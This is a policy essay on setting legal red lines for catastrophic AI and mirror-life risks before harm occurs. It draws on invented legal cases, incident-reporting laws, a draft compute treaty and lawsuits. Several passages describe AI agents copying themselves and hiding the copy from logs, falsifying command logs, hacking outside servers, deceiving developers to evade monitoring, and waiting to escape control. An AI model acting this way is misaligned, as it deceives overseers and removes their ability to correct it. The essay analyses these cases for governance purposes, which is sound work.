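A hypothetical case can include a permanent loss of control, because people can study it without having to safely end or survive a real one. Lawyers have long used invented cases to work out what a rule means, though most of those cases involve disputes over property and injuries.

### Invented cases in law

The American Law Institute, a body of judges, professors and practising lawyers, publishes Restatements, which set out judge-made law as rules with short illustrations. In one, a hunter hands his loaded shotgun to a friend's young daughter, who drops it and breaks her toe. He was careless because someone might have been shot, so he is not liable for the broken toe. He would be liable if the gun had gone off and wounded her. Readers learn from these two imaginary accidents that careless people are liable only for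 the kinds of harm whose risk made their conduct careless.

A Restatement does not bind a court until that court adopts its rule. Legislators can make invented cases binding by enacting them. The Indian Penal Code of 1860 included one in which a man fires a cannon into a crowd without any excuse and kills someone. He is guilty of murder even if he did not intend to kill any particular person.

The *Tallinn Manual* on cyber operations, first published in 2013, is closer to the problem of AI red lines because its authors had few real events to work with. A NATO-affiliated centre in Estonia invited legal experts to work out how existing international law applies to cyberattacks. They agreed on 95 rules and recorded their disagreements in a commentary. One disagreement concerned an imagined cyberattack that crashes a major stock exchange. Some experts thought financial loss alone could not make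 it an "armed attack", which would entitle the victim to use force in self-defence. Others thought the consequences of a crash could be bad enough. They did not settle the question, but treaty drafters now know to specify whether economic damage alone counts.

Law students do something similar in moot courts. In the Jessup competition, teams prepare both sides of an invented dispute between fictional countries and argue it as if before the International Court of Justice. The judges score the advocacy and issue no ruling, but the arguments still show which facts help each side.

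An invented case can therefore show which facts matter and where experts disagree. A good one would have helped the judges in the 1996 nuclear opinion, since no state had described exactly when a limited strike would be lawful. But an invented case cannot show that an event is possible, let alone likely, because its author decides what happens.

### The case against mirror life

Biologists have recently argued for a red line against mirror bacteria, which do not exist. Many biological molecules can take two forms that mirror each other, like left and right hands. All known life builds its DNA from right-handed units and its proteins from left-handed ones, and a mirror bacterium would reverse both. Evolution could not produce one from existing life, because it would have to flip every molecule at once, so somebody would have to build it.

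Scientists warned of the danger of mirror life in 1992, but funders continued to support efforts to create it. In 2019, the US National Science Foundation awarded $4 million to a group that wanted to build mirror cells (Ireland, 2026, *Danger in the mirror*). That same year, the grant-maker Open Philanthropy began funding research by Kevin Esvelt of MIT on biosecurity, including the risks of mirror life (Ornes, *No one's sure if synthetic mirror life will kill us all*).

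In December 2024, 38 scientists concluded in *Confronting risks of mirror life* (Adamala, Agashe and colleagues, 2024) that nobody should create mirror bacteria. Two of them later wrote in Think Global Health that some of the group had spent years working toward the technology. The group's argument relies on a chain of causes, and the evidence is stronger for some links than for others.

Chemists can already make large mirror proteins and long strands of mirror DNA, and other researchers are trying to assemble an ordinary cell from non-living parts. Once someone can build an ordinary bacterium entirely from synthetic parts, the same method should work with mirror parts.

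A mirror bacterium could probably also feed itself outside the laboratory. Some nutrients have no handedness, and common bacteria such as *E. coli* grow well on those alone, so their mirror versions should too. This follows from basic chemistry and is perhaps the strongest part of the argument.

Infection is less certain. Bacteria regularly enter the body through small breaks in the skin, gut and lungs, and the immune system normally clears them. It recognises them largely by the shape of their molecules. In experiments, mirror proteins resisted being cut into the fragments that immune cells recognise, and they did not reliably trigger antibodies. If whole mirror bacteria evaded the immune system in the same way, they might multiply until they killed their host. The same might happen in many animals and plants, since the weakness would not be specific to one species.

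The argument about spread relies more on analogy. Viruses that infect ordinary bacteria could not infect a mirror bacterium, and many other predators might be unable to eat it, so it could behave like an invasive species with few natural enemies. Engineers could make it dependent on a nutrient found only in laboratories, but evolution or human error might undo that, and other people could build a version without the safeguard. Mirror antibiotics might protect some patients, but nobody could treat all the world's forests and oceans with them.

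Adamala and colleagues admit that their analysis is uncertain and say that most of them began as sceptics. They cannot rule out that a mirror bacterium would cause a global catastrophe, though they do not predict that it would. They put the burden of proof on anyone who wants to build such a bacterium.

### What the critics dispute

The molecular biologist Andrew Ellington told Scientific American, in *Creating 'Mirror Life' Could Be Disastrous, Scientists Warn*, that mirror bacteria would be at "a gross competitive disadvantage" and would not survive well. If he is right, the bacteria would not spread as the scenario requires.

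Zhu (2025), whose laboratory makes mirror molecules, has two main objections. The first is that the danger is remote. His group took nearly four years to synthesise a mirror protein fragment of about 470 amino acids, and since 2016 it has been trying to make a simplified mirror ribosome, the part of a cell that builds proteins. Nobody can yet assemble even an ordinary self-replicating cell from biological parts. His second objection is that the immune system might respond more strongly to a whole mirror bacterium than to the isolated proteins in the experiments, because a bacterium also contains sugar chains called glycans, whose handedness varies more than that of proteins.

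Breaking the scenario into separate claims helps researchers choose which experiment to do next. Suppose someone gives a 60% chance to each of four claims: that an escaped mirror bacterium could feed itself, infect many species, withstand predators and competitors, and overwhelm any countermeasures. If the claims are independent, the chance that all four are true is 0.6⁴, or about 13%. If experiments then cut the chance that it could infect many species to 10%, the combined chance falls to about 2%. Paul-Enguerrand Fady, a biosecurity expert at the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, told Ireland that testing immune recognition should not be hard. His centre has proposed experiments that would not bring anyone closer to building a mirror organism. It has also run computer simulations, which suggest that few existing antibiotics would work.

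Even 2% would be a high risk to accept for a disaster of this size, because the ban would have few drawbacks. WHO's *Questions and answers on mirror biology and mirror life* (2026) finds few foreseeable benefits from mirror bacteria, since chemists could make the useful molecules in other ways.

Zhu agrees that scientists should not create dangerous organisms, but he objects to restricting the earlier research. He would delay restrictions until someone assembles an ordinary self-replicating cell from biological parts. A mirror-image cell would still be much harder to make, so governments would have time to act. Waiting is reasonable if they act quickly, but with chemical weapons they took 60 years to adopt a definition their own committees had worked out.

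### How institutions responded

Germany's Central Committee on Biological Safety independently examined the warning in 2025 and supported its key findings, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2025). Ireland reports that signatories at a biotechnology conference that year opposed creating mirror life unless research convincingly showed that it posed no severe risks. UNESCO's bioethics committee recommended a global moratorium, and several American funders said they would not pay for such work. In March 2026, the UN Secretary-General's Scientific Advisory Board called in *Mirror Life* for countries to define "red lines" well before anyone could build a mirror organism.

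There is broad agreement that the main line should separate mirror molecules from anything that can replicate itself. WHO and the UK government's *Mirror life* (2025), a summary of an expert roundtable, both draw it there. Opinions differ on the mirror ribosome. WHO notes that some scientists regard it as a red line, whereas Zhu thinks it could greatly speed up drug discovery. Fady opposes making one but could accept it if nobody ever put it into a cell. As with the stock exchange in the *Tallinn Manual*, working through an imagined event revealed a specific disagreement that a regulator can now settle.

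These statements do not bind any laboratory, although losing funding would stop most. In February 2026, Fady was disappointed that major scientific bodies had not even declared a moratorium on research that would lead directly to mirror life. But *'Mirror life is a very, very bad idea'* (Ireland, 2026) reports that no group is known to be working on a mirror organism. In November 2026, *A Policymaker's Guide to Mirror Life* (Kalra, Nicotra and colleagues, 2026), published by the research institute RAND, still put the technology 10 to 30 years away. *Scientists Fear 'Mirror Life' Could End Humanity* (Nield, 2026) reports that scientists may have found a way to detect mirror life.

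This is the closest parallel to an AI red line drawn before any breach, and it is encouraging, but the biologists had two advantages. They could reason from a symmetry in chemistry, and there is no comparable theory for predicting what a more capable AI system will do. They also asked colleagues to give up something that had few benefits and no industry built on it. A rule that stopped AI companies from training their next models would meet far more resistance.

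### Case collections and exercises for AI

In 2023, Quan Ze Chen, Amy Zhang and colleagues at the University of Washington proposed building repositories of cases for AI. They would first collect questions people might ask an AI system in a field such as law. Experts in that field would identify the facts that affect how the system should answer. A language model would then vary those facts to produce cases nobody had yet encountered, and members of the public would judge and improve these cases. Developers could use the judgments as precedents for new questions.

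The proposal mostly concerns everyday advice, where mistakes are survivable and there are many real cases. But the method does not require the events to have happened, so experts could also apply it to loss of control.

Exercises add to written cases by making players act without knowing all the facts. Gruetzemacher and others have run a role-playing game, *Intelligence Rising*, in which players lead governments and AI companies through an imagined race to build more powerful systems. RAND has run an exercise in which players acting as senior American officials respond to attacks by AI agents that nobody controls. Players who must first work out who or what is attacking them may find that a sensible-looking rule depends on information they would not have.

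An exercise can also test one step in a hypothetical scenario. *Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) describes a 2024 RAND study in which teams playing terrorists planned a biological attack. Access to a language model made little difference to their plans. That result no longer reflects what AI can do, but researchers can reuse the scenario with newer models.

### Three copies of one system

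The IDAIS red line forbids AI systems from copying themselves without human approval, but people could disagree about what counts as approval. Suppose a company tells an AI agent to keep the company's booking website running over a weekend and to back up the site's software, which includes the agent itself, to servers the company rents from another firm. A power cut is forecast.

1. The agent copies itself to the rented servers, leaves the copy switched off and records it in the log.
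2. The agent does the same, except that it starts the copy.
3. The agent starts the copy, as in the second variant, but leaves it out of the log.

Suppose a panel of 20 engineers, lawyers and members of the public judges each variant. Two call the switched-off copy a breach, 11 call the running copy a breach, and all 20 call the hidden copy a breach. Because only one fact changes each time, the drafters can tell which fact affected the panel's judgments.

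They can safely permit ordinary backups and forbid concealment. The panel's split over the running copy reveals a disagreement about approval. Nine people think that an instruction to keep the site running covers starting a second copy, and 11 think that a person must approve the copy itself. More votes would not resolve this, so somebody with authority has to choose. If that person prefers the stricter view, the prohibition might read:

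*An AI system may store a copy of itself where its instructions allow backups. It may not run a copy unless a person has approved that copy, and it may not conceal one.*

The drafters can use this wording to decide all three variants and many others that nobody has written. They could write more variants by changing who owns the servers or whether the company can still delete the copy.

The panel knew about the hidden copy from the story, which is an advantage a real inspector would not have. An inspector reading the log would find no hidden copy listed, whether or not one existed. This is a practical problem, because OpenAI's agents falsified some of their command logs in July 2026. A ban on concealment would need a record that the agent could not edit.

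Engineers could also stage the three variants in a sandbox. They would use the panel's answers to decide which behaviour counts as a breach, and the tests to measure how often a particular system commits one.

### Separating the story from the odds

American law already requires insurers to estimate their losses from disasters that have not happened. Under the federal terrorism insurance programme, they had to do this for a hypothetical car bomb in Atlanta at 11 a.m. on 19 September 2023. The scenario specified the street corner, 100 pounds of TNT, the amount of radioactive caesium and the wind direction.

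Carpenter and colleagues propose a routine process for studying hypothetical AI catastrophes. One group would write a detailed catastrophe story, and a separate group of underwriters, people experienced in pricing risk, would estimate its probability and cost. An agency would publish the story with the estimates, and the process would start again with a new story. Separating the groups matters because writers may become attached to their own scenarios, while an underwriter can accept that a story is coherent and still put its probability close to zero.

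Their mathematical model measures what an analyst misses by considering only past events. Let λ be the expected number of times per year that an imagined disaster would happen, ξ its average cost, and π the chance that the analyst would have thought of it anyway. On average, she underestimates the yearly loss by (1 − π)λξ. If a disaster costing $50 billion is expected once every 500 years, the expected loss is $100 million a year. An analyst with a 20% chance of thinking of it would miss $80 million of that on average.

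The model assumes that the underwriters' errors in estimating the cost average out to zero. This assumption is optimistic, because nobody can check an estimate against a disaster that has not happened, and underwriters with the same training may all err in the same direction.

Expected losses are also unhelpful when a breach is unrecoverable. If a scenario ends with the destruction of civilisation, almost any probability above zero gives an enormous expected loss, so a regulator could justify banning anything that someone can write a frightening scenario about. Carpenter and colleagues warn against this and say that scenarios should also include people's likely best response.

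The stories may be more useful for finding where a line could go. In one, a terrorist asks an AI system for lethal molecules that are cheap to make, produces a nerve agent in a borrowed laboratory and spreads it on the New York subway. If the system refuses, or the authorities learn of the request, the attack may never happen. A rule that forbids the system to answer would apply while people can still prevent the deaths.

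### Vivid stories, shared blind spots and the charge of folly

Schauer worried that the case in front of a judge distorts the law. An invented case could distort it more, because its author picks the facts. Sana Zakaria of RAND Europe told Ireland that many experts at first thought self-regulation might be enough to prevent mirror life. After hearing RAND's scenarios, a lot of them decided that existing controls were inadequate. They may have thought through consequences they had skipped, or the stories may simply have alarmed them.

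Changing one fact at a time reduces this problem. If all three copying variants are equally alarming, alarm cannot explain why the panel answers them differently. Alarm can still make the panel overestimate how likely each variant is, which is a good reason to get the probability estimates from someone else.

Blind spots are harder to remove. Western lawyers dominated the first *Tallinn Manual* group, and its organisers recruited more widely for the second edition. Carpenter and colleagues recommend diverse teams and outside audits, but concede that there will be some scenarios nobody thinks of. A problem peculiar to AI is that a system could read the published stories and choose a method not in them. Carpenter and colleagues suggest keeping some stories private, although that would make it harder for experts to check them. Drafters can also define the forbidden result instead of listing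 methods, as the Chemical Weapons Convention does by covering toxic chemicals nobody has yet invented.

*The Folly of Regulating against AI's Existential Threat* (2022) argues that regulators would hold back useful work because they cannot tell which research is dangerous, partly because the risks are neither imminent nor probable. It adds that national rules would help rogue states, and international ones would fail because nobody could verify compliance. It recommends that governments subsidise safe AI instead of regulating, which would also teach them about the dangers.

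The claim about imminence looks much weaker after July 2026, when hundreds of agents broke into another company's servers. Mirror life also counts against the idea that experts cannot identify dangerous research in advance, since they have named specific products that nobody should make, such as a complete mirror genome. Subsidies for safe AI are compatible with a short list of prohibitions, and could fund experiments that test each step of an imagined disaster.

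The objection about verification is stronger, because agreeing on a hypothetical case does not give an inspector a way to find a real breach. For mirror life, Adamala and colleagues suggest considering a system to monitor purchases of the chemical units used to assemble mirror DNA. Governments could similarly track large purchases of AI chips, but a finished AI system is software, and someone who steals a copy does not need to buy the chips used to train it.

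## Laws and treaty drafts that place the line before the harm

Stealing a copy of a powerful AI system is a crime even before the thief uses it. Without waiting for a catastrophe, one court can try the thief and another can decide whether a departing engineer who kept an old copy also committed theft.

Placing the line before the harm is the main reply to the argument that red lines cannot be learned from precedent. If a line forbids a step that comes before the catastrophe, such as running a powerful system without a working off switch, courts will almost certainly still be functioning after the first breach, and probably after the tenth. By then judges will have decided a good deal about what "working" means. The chance that a breach is unrecoverable, *q*, falls close to zero for the earlier line.

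### Offences that need no victim

Criminal law has long placed the line before the harm. In England, a person who intends a crime is guilty of attempting it once they do something "more than merely preparatory". Parliament left that phrase vague in 1981, and judges have clarified it case by case since. In 1990, appeal judges upheld the attempted murder conviction of a man who had climbed into his rival's car and pointed a loaded shotgun at him, although he argued that he still had to release the safety catch and pull the trigger. In 1996, they quashed the conviction of a man seen in a school lavatory whose rucksack held a large knife, rope and masking tape, because he had not approached any pupil. Nobody died in either case, and the rulings gave police a better idea of how long they must wait. If Parliament thinks the second ruling makes them wait too long, it can change the law before a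 kidnapping happens.

Endangerment offences do not require an intention to harm. In many American states, someone who recklessly fires a rifle into an occupied house commits a crime even if the bullet hits no one.

Possession laws draw the line at an even earlier stage. In 1995, an Ohio man named Larry Wayne Harris used false laboratory credentials to order three vials of plague bacteria by post. Possessing them was not a federal crime, so prosecutors charged him with fraud. Harris had infected nobody, but his case showed legislators the gap in the law. Congress tightened the rules on transferring dangerous germs in 1996, and in 2001 it banned possessing them in a type or quantity that no peaceful purpose justifies.

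Such laws can also cover too much, and survivable cases help courts make them more precise. The United States adopted the Chemical Weapons Convention's broad definition of a chemical weapon in its ban on these weapons of mass killing. Carol Anne Bond, a Pennsylvania woman, later smeared chemicals on the car door and letterbox of her husband's lover. The lover burned her thumb and rinsed it under a tap. Federal prosecutors charged Bond under the ban, but in 2014 the Supreme Court ruled that it did not cover such a local crime.

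### Soering and orders to wait

Human-rights judges sometimes rule before a harm occurs if it would be irreparable. Virginia wanted to try Jens Soering, a young German held in Britain, for murdering his girlfriend's parents, and the British government had agreed to extradite him. In *Soering v United Kingdom* (1989), the European Court of Human Rights held that extradition would violate the ban on inhuman treatment, because he faced a real risk of years on death row. The court does not normally rule on violations that have not happened, but it made an exception because of the "serious and irreparable nature of the alleged suffering risked". Virginia later agreed not to seek the death penalty, and Britain extradited him.

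The ruling came in time only because Britain had agreed to hold Soering while the judges considered his case. A court's request or order to preserve the situation while it considers a case is called an interim measure, and governments sometimes ignore one. On 3 March 1999, the International Court of Justice ordered the United States to do what it could to delay the execution of Walter LaGrand, a German citizen, until the court had heard his case. Arizona executed him that day. Two years later, the court ruled that its interim orders are binding. The judges could still clarify the law for later prisoners after LaGrand's death, but nobody would be left to clarify it if a developer ignored an order to stop a training run and caused an unrecoverable breach.

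*Soering* offers AI law a useful test, since the applicant had to show a real risk of harm but not that the harm was probable. But the judges could reason from Virginia's record of seven executions since 1977, with an average of six to eight years between trial and execution. A judge deciding whether a training run carries a real risk of permanent loss of control has no comparable record.

### What developers must report

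The AI laws now in force mostly require developers to plan for catastrophes, publish their plans and report certain incidents. California Legislature's *SB-53 Artificial intelligence models* (2025) defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to over $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The definition covers only incidents in which the model gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; carries out a cyberattack or the equivalent of a serious crime without meaningful human oversight; or evades the control of its developer or user.

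The law lists four kinds of "critical safety incident" that a developer must report to the state. Three require actual harm. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk. This fourth category excludes deception in a test designed to provoke it.

Suppose an AI agent escapes its developer's control and switches off the ventilators on a hospital ward. If a patient is injured, the developer has 15 days to report the loss of control. If the nurses restart every ventilator before anyone is hurt, the developer doesn't have to report anything unless the agent also deceived it in the way the law describes. The second case is the kind of near miss that American nuclear plants have to report, and it is the more useful one to learn from because the patients are unharmed.

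New York's RAISE Act has the same harm thresholds and four kinds of incident (New York State Senate, *An act to amend the general business law*, 2026). It gives developers much less time to report, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The act takes effect on 1 January 2027.

A developer can meet its duties under the EU's AI Act by following the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) or by showing compliance in another way (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Overview of the Code of Practice*, 2025). The code sets deadlines for a first report within 2 to 15 days, depending on severity, updates every four weeks, and a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident (Future of Life Institute, 2025). A near miss may oblige a company to reassess its own safety framework, but these deadlines apply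 to serious incidents.

| Text | Deadline for the first report | Events without injury that a developer must report |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | 15 days, or 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger | Deception that defeats the developer's controls and materially increases catastrophic risk |
| RAISE Act | 72 hours, or 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger | The same |
| EU code | 2 to 15 days | Serious cybersecurity breaches, including a model copying out its own weights |

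So developers do not have to report most near misses, and there seem to be many. *Stop calling it safe* (Stan, 2026) describes a court filing by Florida that cites press reports of tens of thousands of incidents under investigation at OpenAI and Anthropic. Most of these incidents probably injured no one.

Outsiders will learn less from the incidents that developers do report than they would from a court's rulings. Both states exempt the reports from public-records law. From 2028, New York's regulator must publish a yearly summary that anonymises and combines the incidents. A developer reading it could learn that some company's model had deceived its engineers, but perhaps not how.

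Neither state law forbids training or releasing a dangerous model. A developer that misses a deadline or publishes a false statement breaks the law, and judges may in time build up useful precedents on those violations, but these would not settle how much autonomy a system may have. European enforcement could go further, since the Commission can demand access to a model or order its recall. According to Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026), the EU's AI Office has asked OpenAI and Anthropic for information about agents that hacked outside organisations, although lawyers dispute whether the AI Act applies.

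### A draft treaty against premature superintelligence

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), a proposal by four researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, does contain outright bans. The researchers want the United States and China to lead a coalition that stops anyone from building AI substantially smarter than humans at every cognitive task until it can be done safely, which they think might take decades. They draw the line at the size of a training run, measured in arithmetic operations, rather than at superintelligence itself, because they believe people could not recover from getting superintelligence wrong.

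The draft agreement by Scher and colleagues would ban training runs above 10^24 operations. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 would need approval and monitoring, and smaller ones would be unrestricted. Some well-known models already exceed the upper limit. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from early 2025, took about 4 × 10^24 operations to train. Scher and colleagues also want to ban research that leads towards superintelligence or would make the agreement harder to verify.

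Inspectors would check compliance by tracking the specialised chips that large runs need. Nobody would be allowed to keep more computing power than 16 Nvidia H100 chips provide, worth about $500,000 in 2025, outside a monitored building. Sixteen H100s running at half their top speed would need roughly two years to reach 10^24 operations, so a small hidden cluster could not easily break the limit.

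An Executive Council, with the United States and China as its first members, would govern the agreement and could change the thresholds. Doubtful cases would arise. Suppose a company trains three models with 4 × 10^23 operations each and then merges them into one. Each run is below the limit, but the total, 1.2 × 10^24, is above it. If the Council counts the total, other companies will know that they can't avoid the limit this way.

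A council of two could give that ruling within hours or days, while inspectors kept the merged model switched off. OQ waited more than five years for a ruling on her credit score. Speed matters more for a training run, because a ruling may be useful only before the run ends. But the judges would also be the main parties, and each would have a reason to excuse its own companies. For that reason, Scher and colleagues emphasize the two countries' independent checks on each other. They concede that the political will for such an agreement does not yet exist.

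### Damages for a catastrophe that did not happen

Gabriel Weil, an American law professor, doubts that regulators know enough to write safety rules for AI and would rather make developers pay for the risks they take. He accepts that no company could pay for a million deaths, the problem Shavell described. In *Your AI Breaks It?*, he therefore proposes that courts make developers pay before a catastrophe happens. When a system causes a harm small enough to compensate, but in a way that suggests it could have been catastrophic, the court would add punitive damages for the risk the developer took. In his example, an AI system running a drug trial manipulates people into taking part, and some suffer terrible side effects. The developer would compensate them for their injuries and also pay punitive damages for releasing a system that might have deceived people on a much larger scale.

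In a podcast interview, AXRP's *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil*, he imagines a system with a 1 in 10,000 chance of killing a million people and a 1 in a million chance of killing everyone. With a world population of about 8 billion, the expected number of deaths is

1,000,000/10,000 + 8,000,000,000/1,000,000 = 100 + 8,000 = 8,100

American agencies value a life at about $10 million when they weigh safety rules, which makes the expected loss $81 billion. Weil understands that insurance policies cover at most around $10 billion. If such a system would typically cause ten compensable near misses, a court could award $8.1 billion in damages for each, and the developer could insure against them. If it would cause only one, the court would have to award all $81 billion at once, and the plaintiff might never collect most of it.

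The scheme depends on near misses being far more common than catastrophes. Weil calculates that if 1,000 near misses occur for every catastrophe, punitive damages can cover a harm 1,000 times larger than the biggest insurable one. If the insurable limit is $10 billion, that is $10 trillion, or a million deaths. With only ten near misses per catastrophe, the scheme covers 10,000 deaths. Covering human extinction would require 8 million near misses per catastrophe.

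A misaligned system that manipulates trial participants reveals its misalignment early, but Weil acknowledges that a more aware one might serve its users faithfully until it had a chance to escape their control. The most dangerous systems might therefore produce the fewest cases. If warning shots turn out to be rare, he would consider requiring approval before release, as the United States does for new drugs.

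American law would also have to change. Courts now award punitive damages only for malice or recklessness, and the Constitution limits how far the award can exceed the compensation. The Supreme Court has said that few awards of ten times the compensation or more will be valid. A trial participant with $1 million of injuries could therefore win perhaps $9 million in punitive damages, but the calculated amount is in the billions.

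One advantage of Weil's proposal over the reporting laws is that in every such case, a court would hear experts from both sides on how close the system came to a catastrophe and then have to name a figure. The proposal does not require juries to be accurate, as long as their figures are not consistently too high or too low. But somebody has to be hurt first, so if the nurses restart the ventilators in time, no patient has an injury to sue over.

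### The suit to halt frontier development

On 12 November 2026, four American non-profits sued five AI companies in San Francisco, asking the court to act before a catastrophe (Claims Journal, *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development*, 2026). They want an order against further development of products such as ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude. They rely on California's law against unfair business practices and argue that the companies are creating a public nuisance.

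Bot Mutiny lists the five practices that the plaintiffs call unlawful. Three involve deploying systems that pose catastrophic risks, that hack other people's computers, or that can escape their developers' control. The other two apply earlier, to developing AI that improves itself and to developing artificial general intelligence or superintelligence. Banning these two would amount to upstream prohibitions, which no legislature has enacted and which the plaintiffs want a judge to find in a law written for unfair competition.

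Judges are usually reluctant to stop an activity because of harm it might cause, so Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) opens with harm that has already occurred, beginning with the Hugging Face attack and an agent's unauthorised access to an Australian government health database. It then quotes the defendants, including the Anthropic chief executive's estimate of about a 25% chance that AI goes "really, really badly" and the company's warning to investors that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic incident.

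These quotations take the place of the record the judges had in *Soering*. They make it awkward for the companies to call the danger fanciful, but a judge cannot learn from an executive's guess which training run would be dangerous. The remedy is also far more drastic, since this order would stop five companies' main line of work, while Britain only had to keep one prisoner a little longer.

The plaintiffs must also show that the companies have injured them. *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* (Swenson, 2026) reports that the plaintiffs claim to have diverted resources from other work to deal with the threat. California's Supreme Court accepted a similar argument from a doctors' association in 2023, so this requirement may be easier to meet than it sounds.

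No court appears to have ruled on the suit by early December. A judge who thinks a general halt goes too far could still find one practice unlawful, most plausibly the release of systems that hack other people's computers, because that has already happened. Such a ruling would set a precedent for a behaviour red line, but the court would again be acting after a survivable harm.

Other plaintiffs are trying the same approach. In September, Florida asked a judge to stop OpenAI from developing new models without independent safeguards. Stan reports that Florida argued in its motion that the company's leaders "have asked the government to tie them to the mast". According to Claims Journal, the motion was still pending in mid-November, and eight more states had sued in October, seeking among other things to bar OpenAI from developing self-improving models unless it can ensure that they share human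 values. After Florida's motion, OpenAI said it had paused training its most capable models until it had more safeguards. Companies that slow down together also face legal risk. Bot Mutiny mentions a separate suit accusing four developers of illegally agreeing to do so.

### Harmless breaches and arbitrary numbers

An upstream prohibition also applies to people who would never have caused the harm. Under the draft treaty, a hospital that used 2 × 10^24 operations to train a model would break the law even if the model could only read X-rays. Defenders can answer that possession laws have always done this. Most people who keep a vial of plague bacteria at home will not release it, but the law punishes them all because nobody can identify the exceptions in time. That answer is good for plague bacteria, since hardly anyone needs them at home, but it is weaker for large computers, which many people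 use.

The numbers look arbitrary too. Nobody thinks that a disaster with 51 victims differs in kind from one with 49, or that a model becomes dangerous at exactly 10^24 operations. This worries defenders less, since a speed limit is just as arbitrary and drivers are still better off knowing it. But a speed limit has exceptions for ambulances, while a red line is supposed to hold whatever the expected benefit. That strictness is hard to defend for a round number. A sensible compromise would keep the red line absolute and treat the training limit as an ordinary rule that protects it. A body like the Executive Council could grant exceptions to the limit. The hospital could then apply for one, and its application would become another case.

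### Computing power as a proxy

Legislators use computing power to decide which models a law covers because they can measure it before anyone knows what a model can do, but such thresholds become outdated quickly. SB 53 and the RAISE Act cover only "frontier" models, defined as those trained with more than 10^26 operations. *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (机器之心, December 2026) reported that Anthropic's chief architect, Sam McCandlish, had disclosed that most of the Claude models released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, used less than that. Neither law therefore requires developers to report incidents involving those models, though SB 53 encourages them to.

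On the forum LessWrong, backslashN (*backslashN's Shortform*, 2026) called the news really bad for treaties that rely on monitoring computing power. Another commenter replied that Anthropic's strongest models may still have used more than 10^26 operations. Even if that is true, a definition from September 2025 missed some models at or near the frontier 15 months later.

The draft treaty has the same problem. Suppose the computing power needed to reach a given level of ability falls by two-thirds each year. After about 15 months, a legal run of 10^24 operations would match DeepSeek-R1. After two years, a hidden cluster of 16 chips could take under three months, instead of two years, to match what a 10^24 run achieves today. To hold the permitted level of ability steady, the Council would have to cut the limit by two-thirds every year.

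Scher and colleagues expect this, so they let the Council change the thresholds and want to ban much of the research that makes training more efficient. But research is harder to police than chips, and enforcing the ban requires interviews and whistleblowers.

Other measures might go out of date more slowly. In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed limits based partly on pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts text after the first stage of its training. Companies would agree not to pass each limit until they could understand and monitor their models well enough. Because loss measures the result of training, companies could not use more efficient methods to get around the limit, as they can with limits on computing power. But Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, notes that pretraining loss does not depend on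 the second stage of training, in which models learn to write code and solve scientific problems. Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, likes loss as a research tool but sees three drawbacks in basing a limit on it.

### The missing link to the catastrophe

A more basic difficulty, which would remain even with a perfect measure, is that case-by-case rulings can make the upstream rule precise without showing that it is in the right place. Suppose the Executive Council ruled on 100 oversized training runs and nothing terrible followed from any of them. Its members would learn a lot about how to count operations, when to add runs together and which excuses to accept, but with no harmful case to compare, they would not learn whether 10^24 operations is anywhere near the point of danger.

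Older upstream laws had less of this problem. Legislators could set a limit for alcohol in drivers' blood because they had records of thousands of crashes. The judges who decided when preparation becomes attempted murder already knew what murder was. Scher and colleagues, by contrast, state that nobody knows how large a training run must be to reach dangerous capabilities.

They answer that the two possible mistakes are unequal. If the limit is too low, people lose some useful AI for a few years and can raise it later, but if it is too high, they may lose everything. Many experts put the chance of extinction from AI at around 10%, and regulators do not tolerate anything like that risk from nuclear plants. The same reasoning made waiting worthwhile in the two-period example, and it supports starting with a strict limit. It does not show that the limit should be 10^24, since it would support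 10^23 almost as well. To choose between them, the Council would need other evidence, such as staged tests of models trained at each size.

Defenders also have to explain how anyone would discover that a limit is too strict. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) found no comparable arms-control or environmental treaty that specifies the conditions under which it lapses entirely. For AI, Finke recommends a fixed period during which a new organisation works out what would make further development safe. Parties could withdraw in extraordinary circumstances, and he suggests requiring four months' notice because that is about the shortest time in which anyone has built a frontier data centre. The organisation could ask a council of experts whether the danger had fallen enough, or set specific technical problems for researchers to solve first. Finke observes that the conditions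 easiest to verify tend to be the least accurate guides to the risk. The experts would also have to judge the danger without training any of the models that the treaty forbids.
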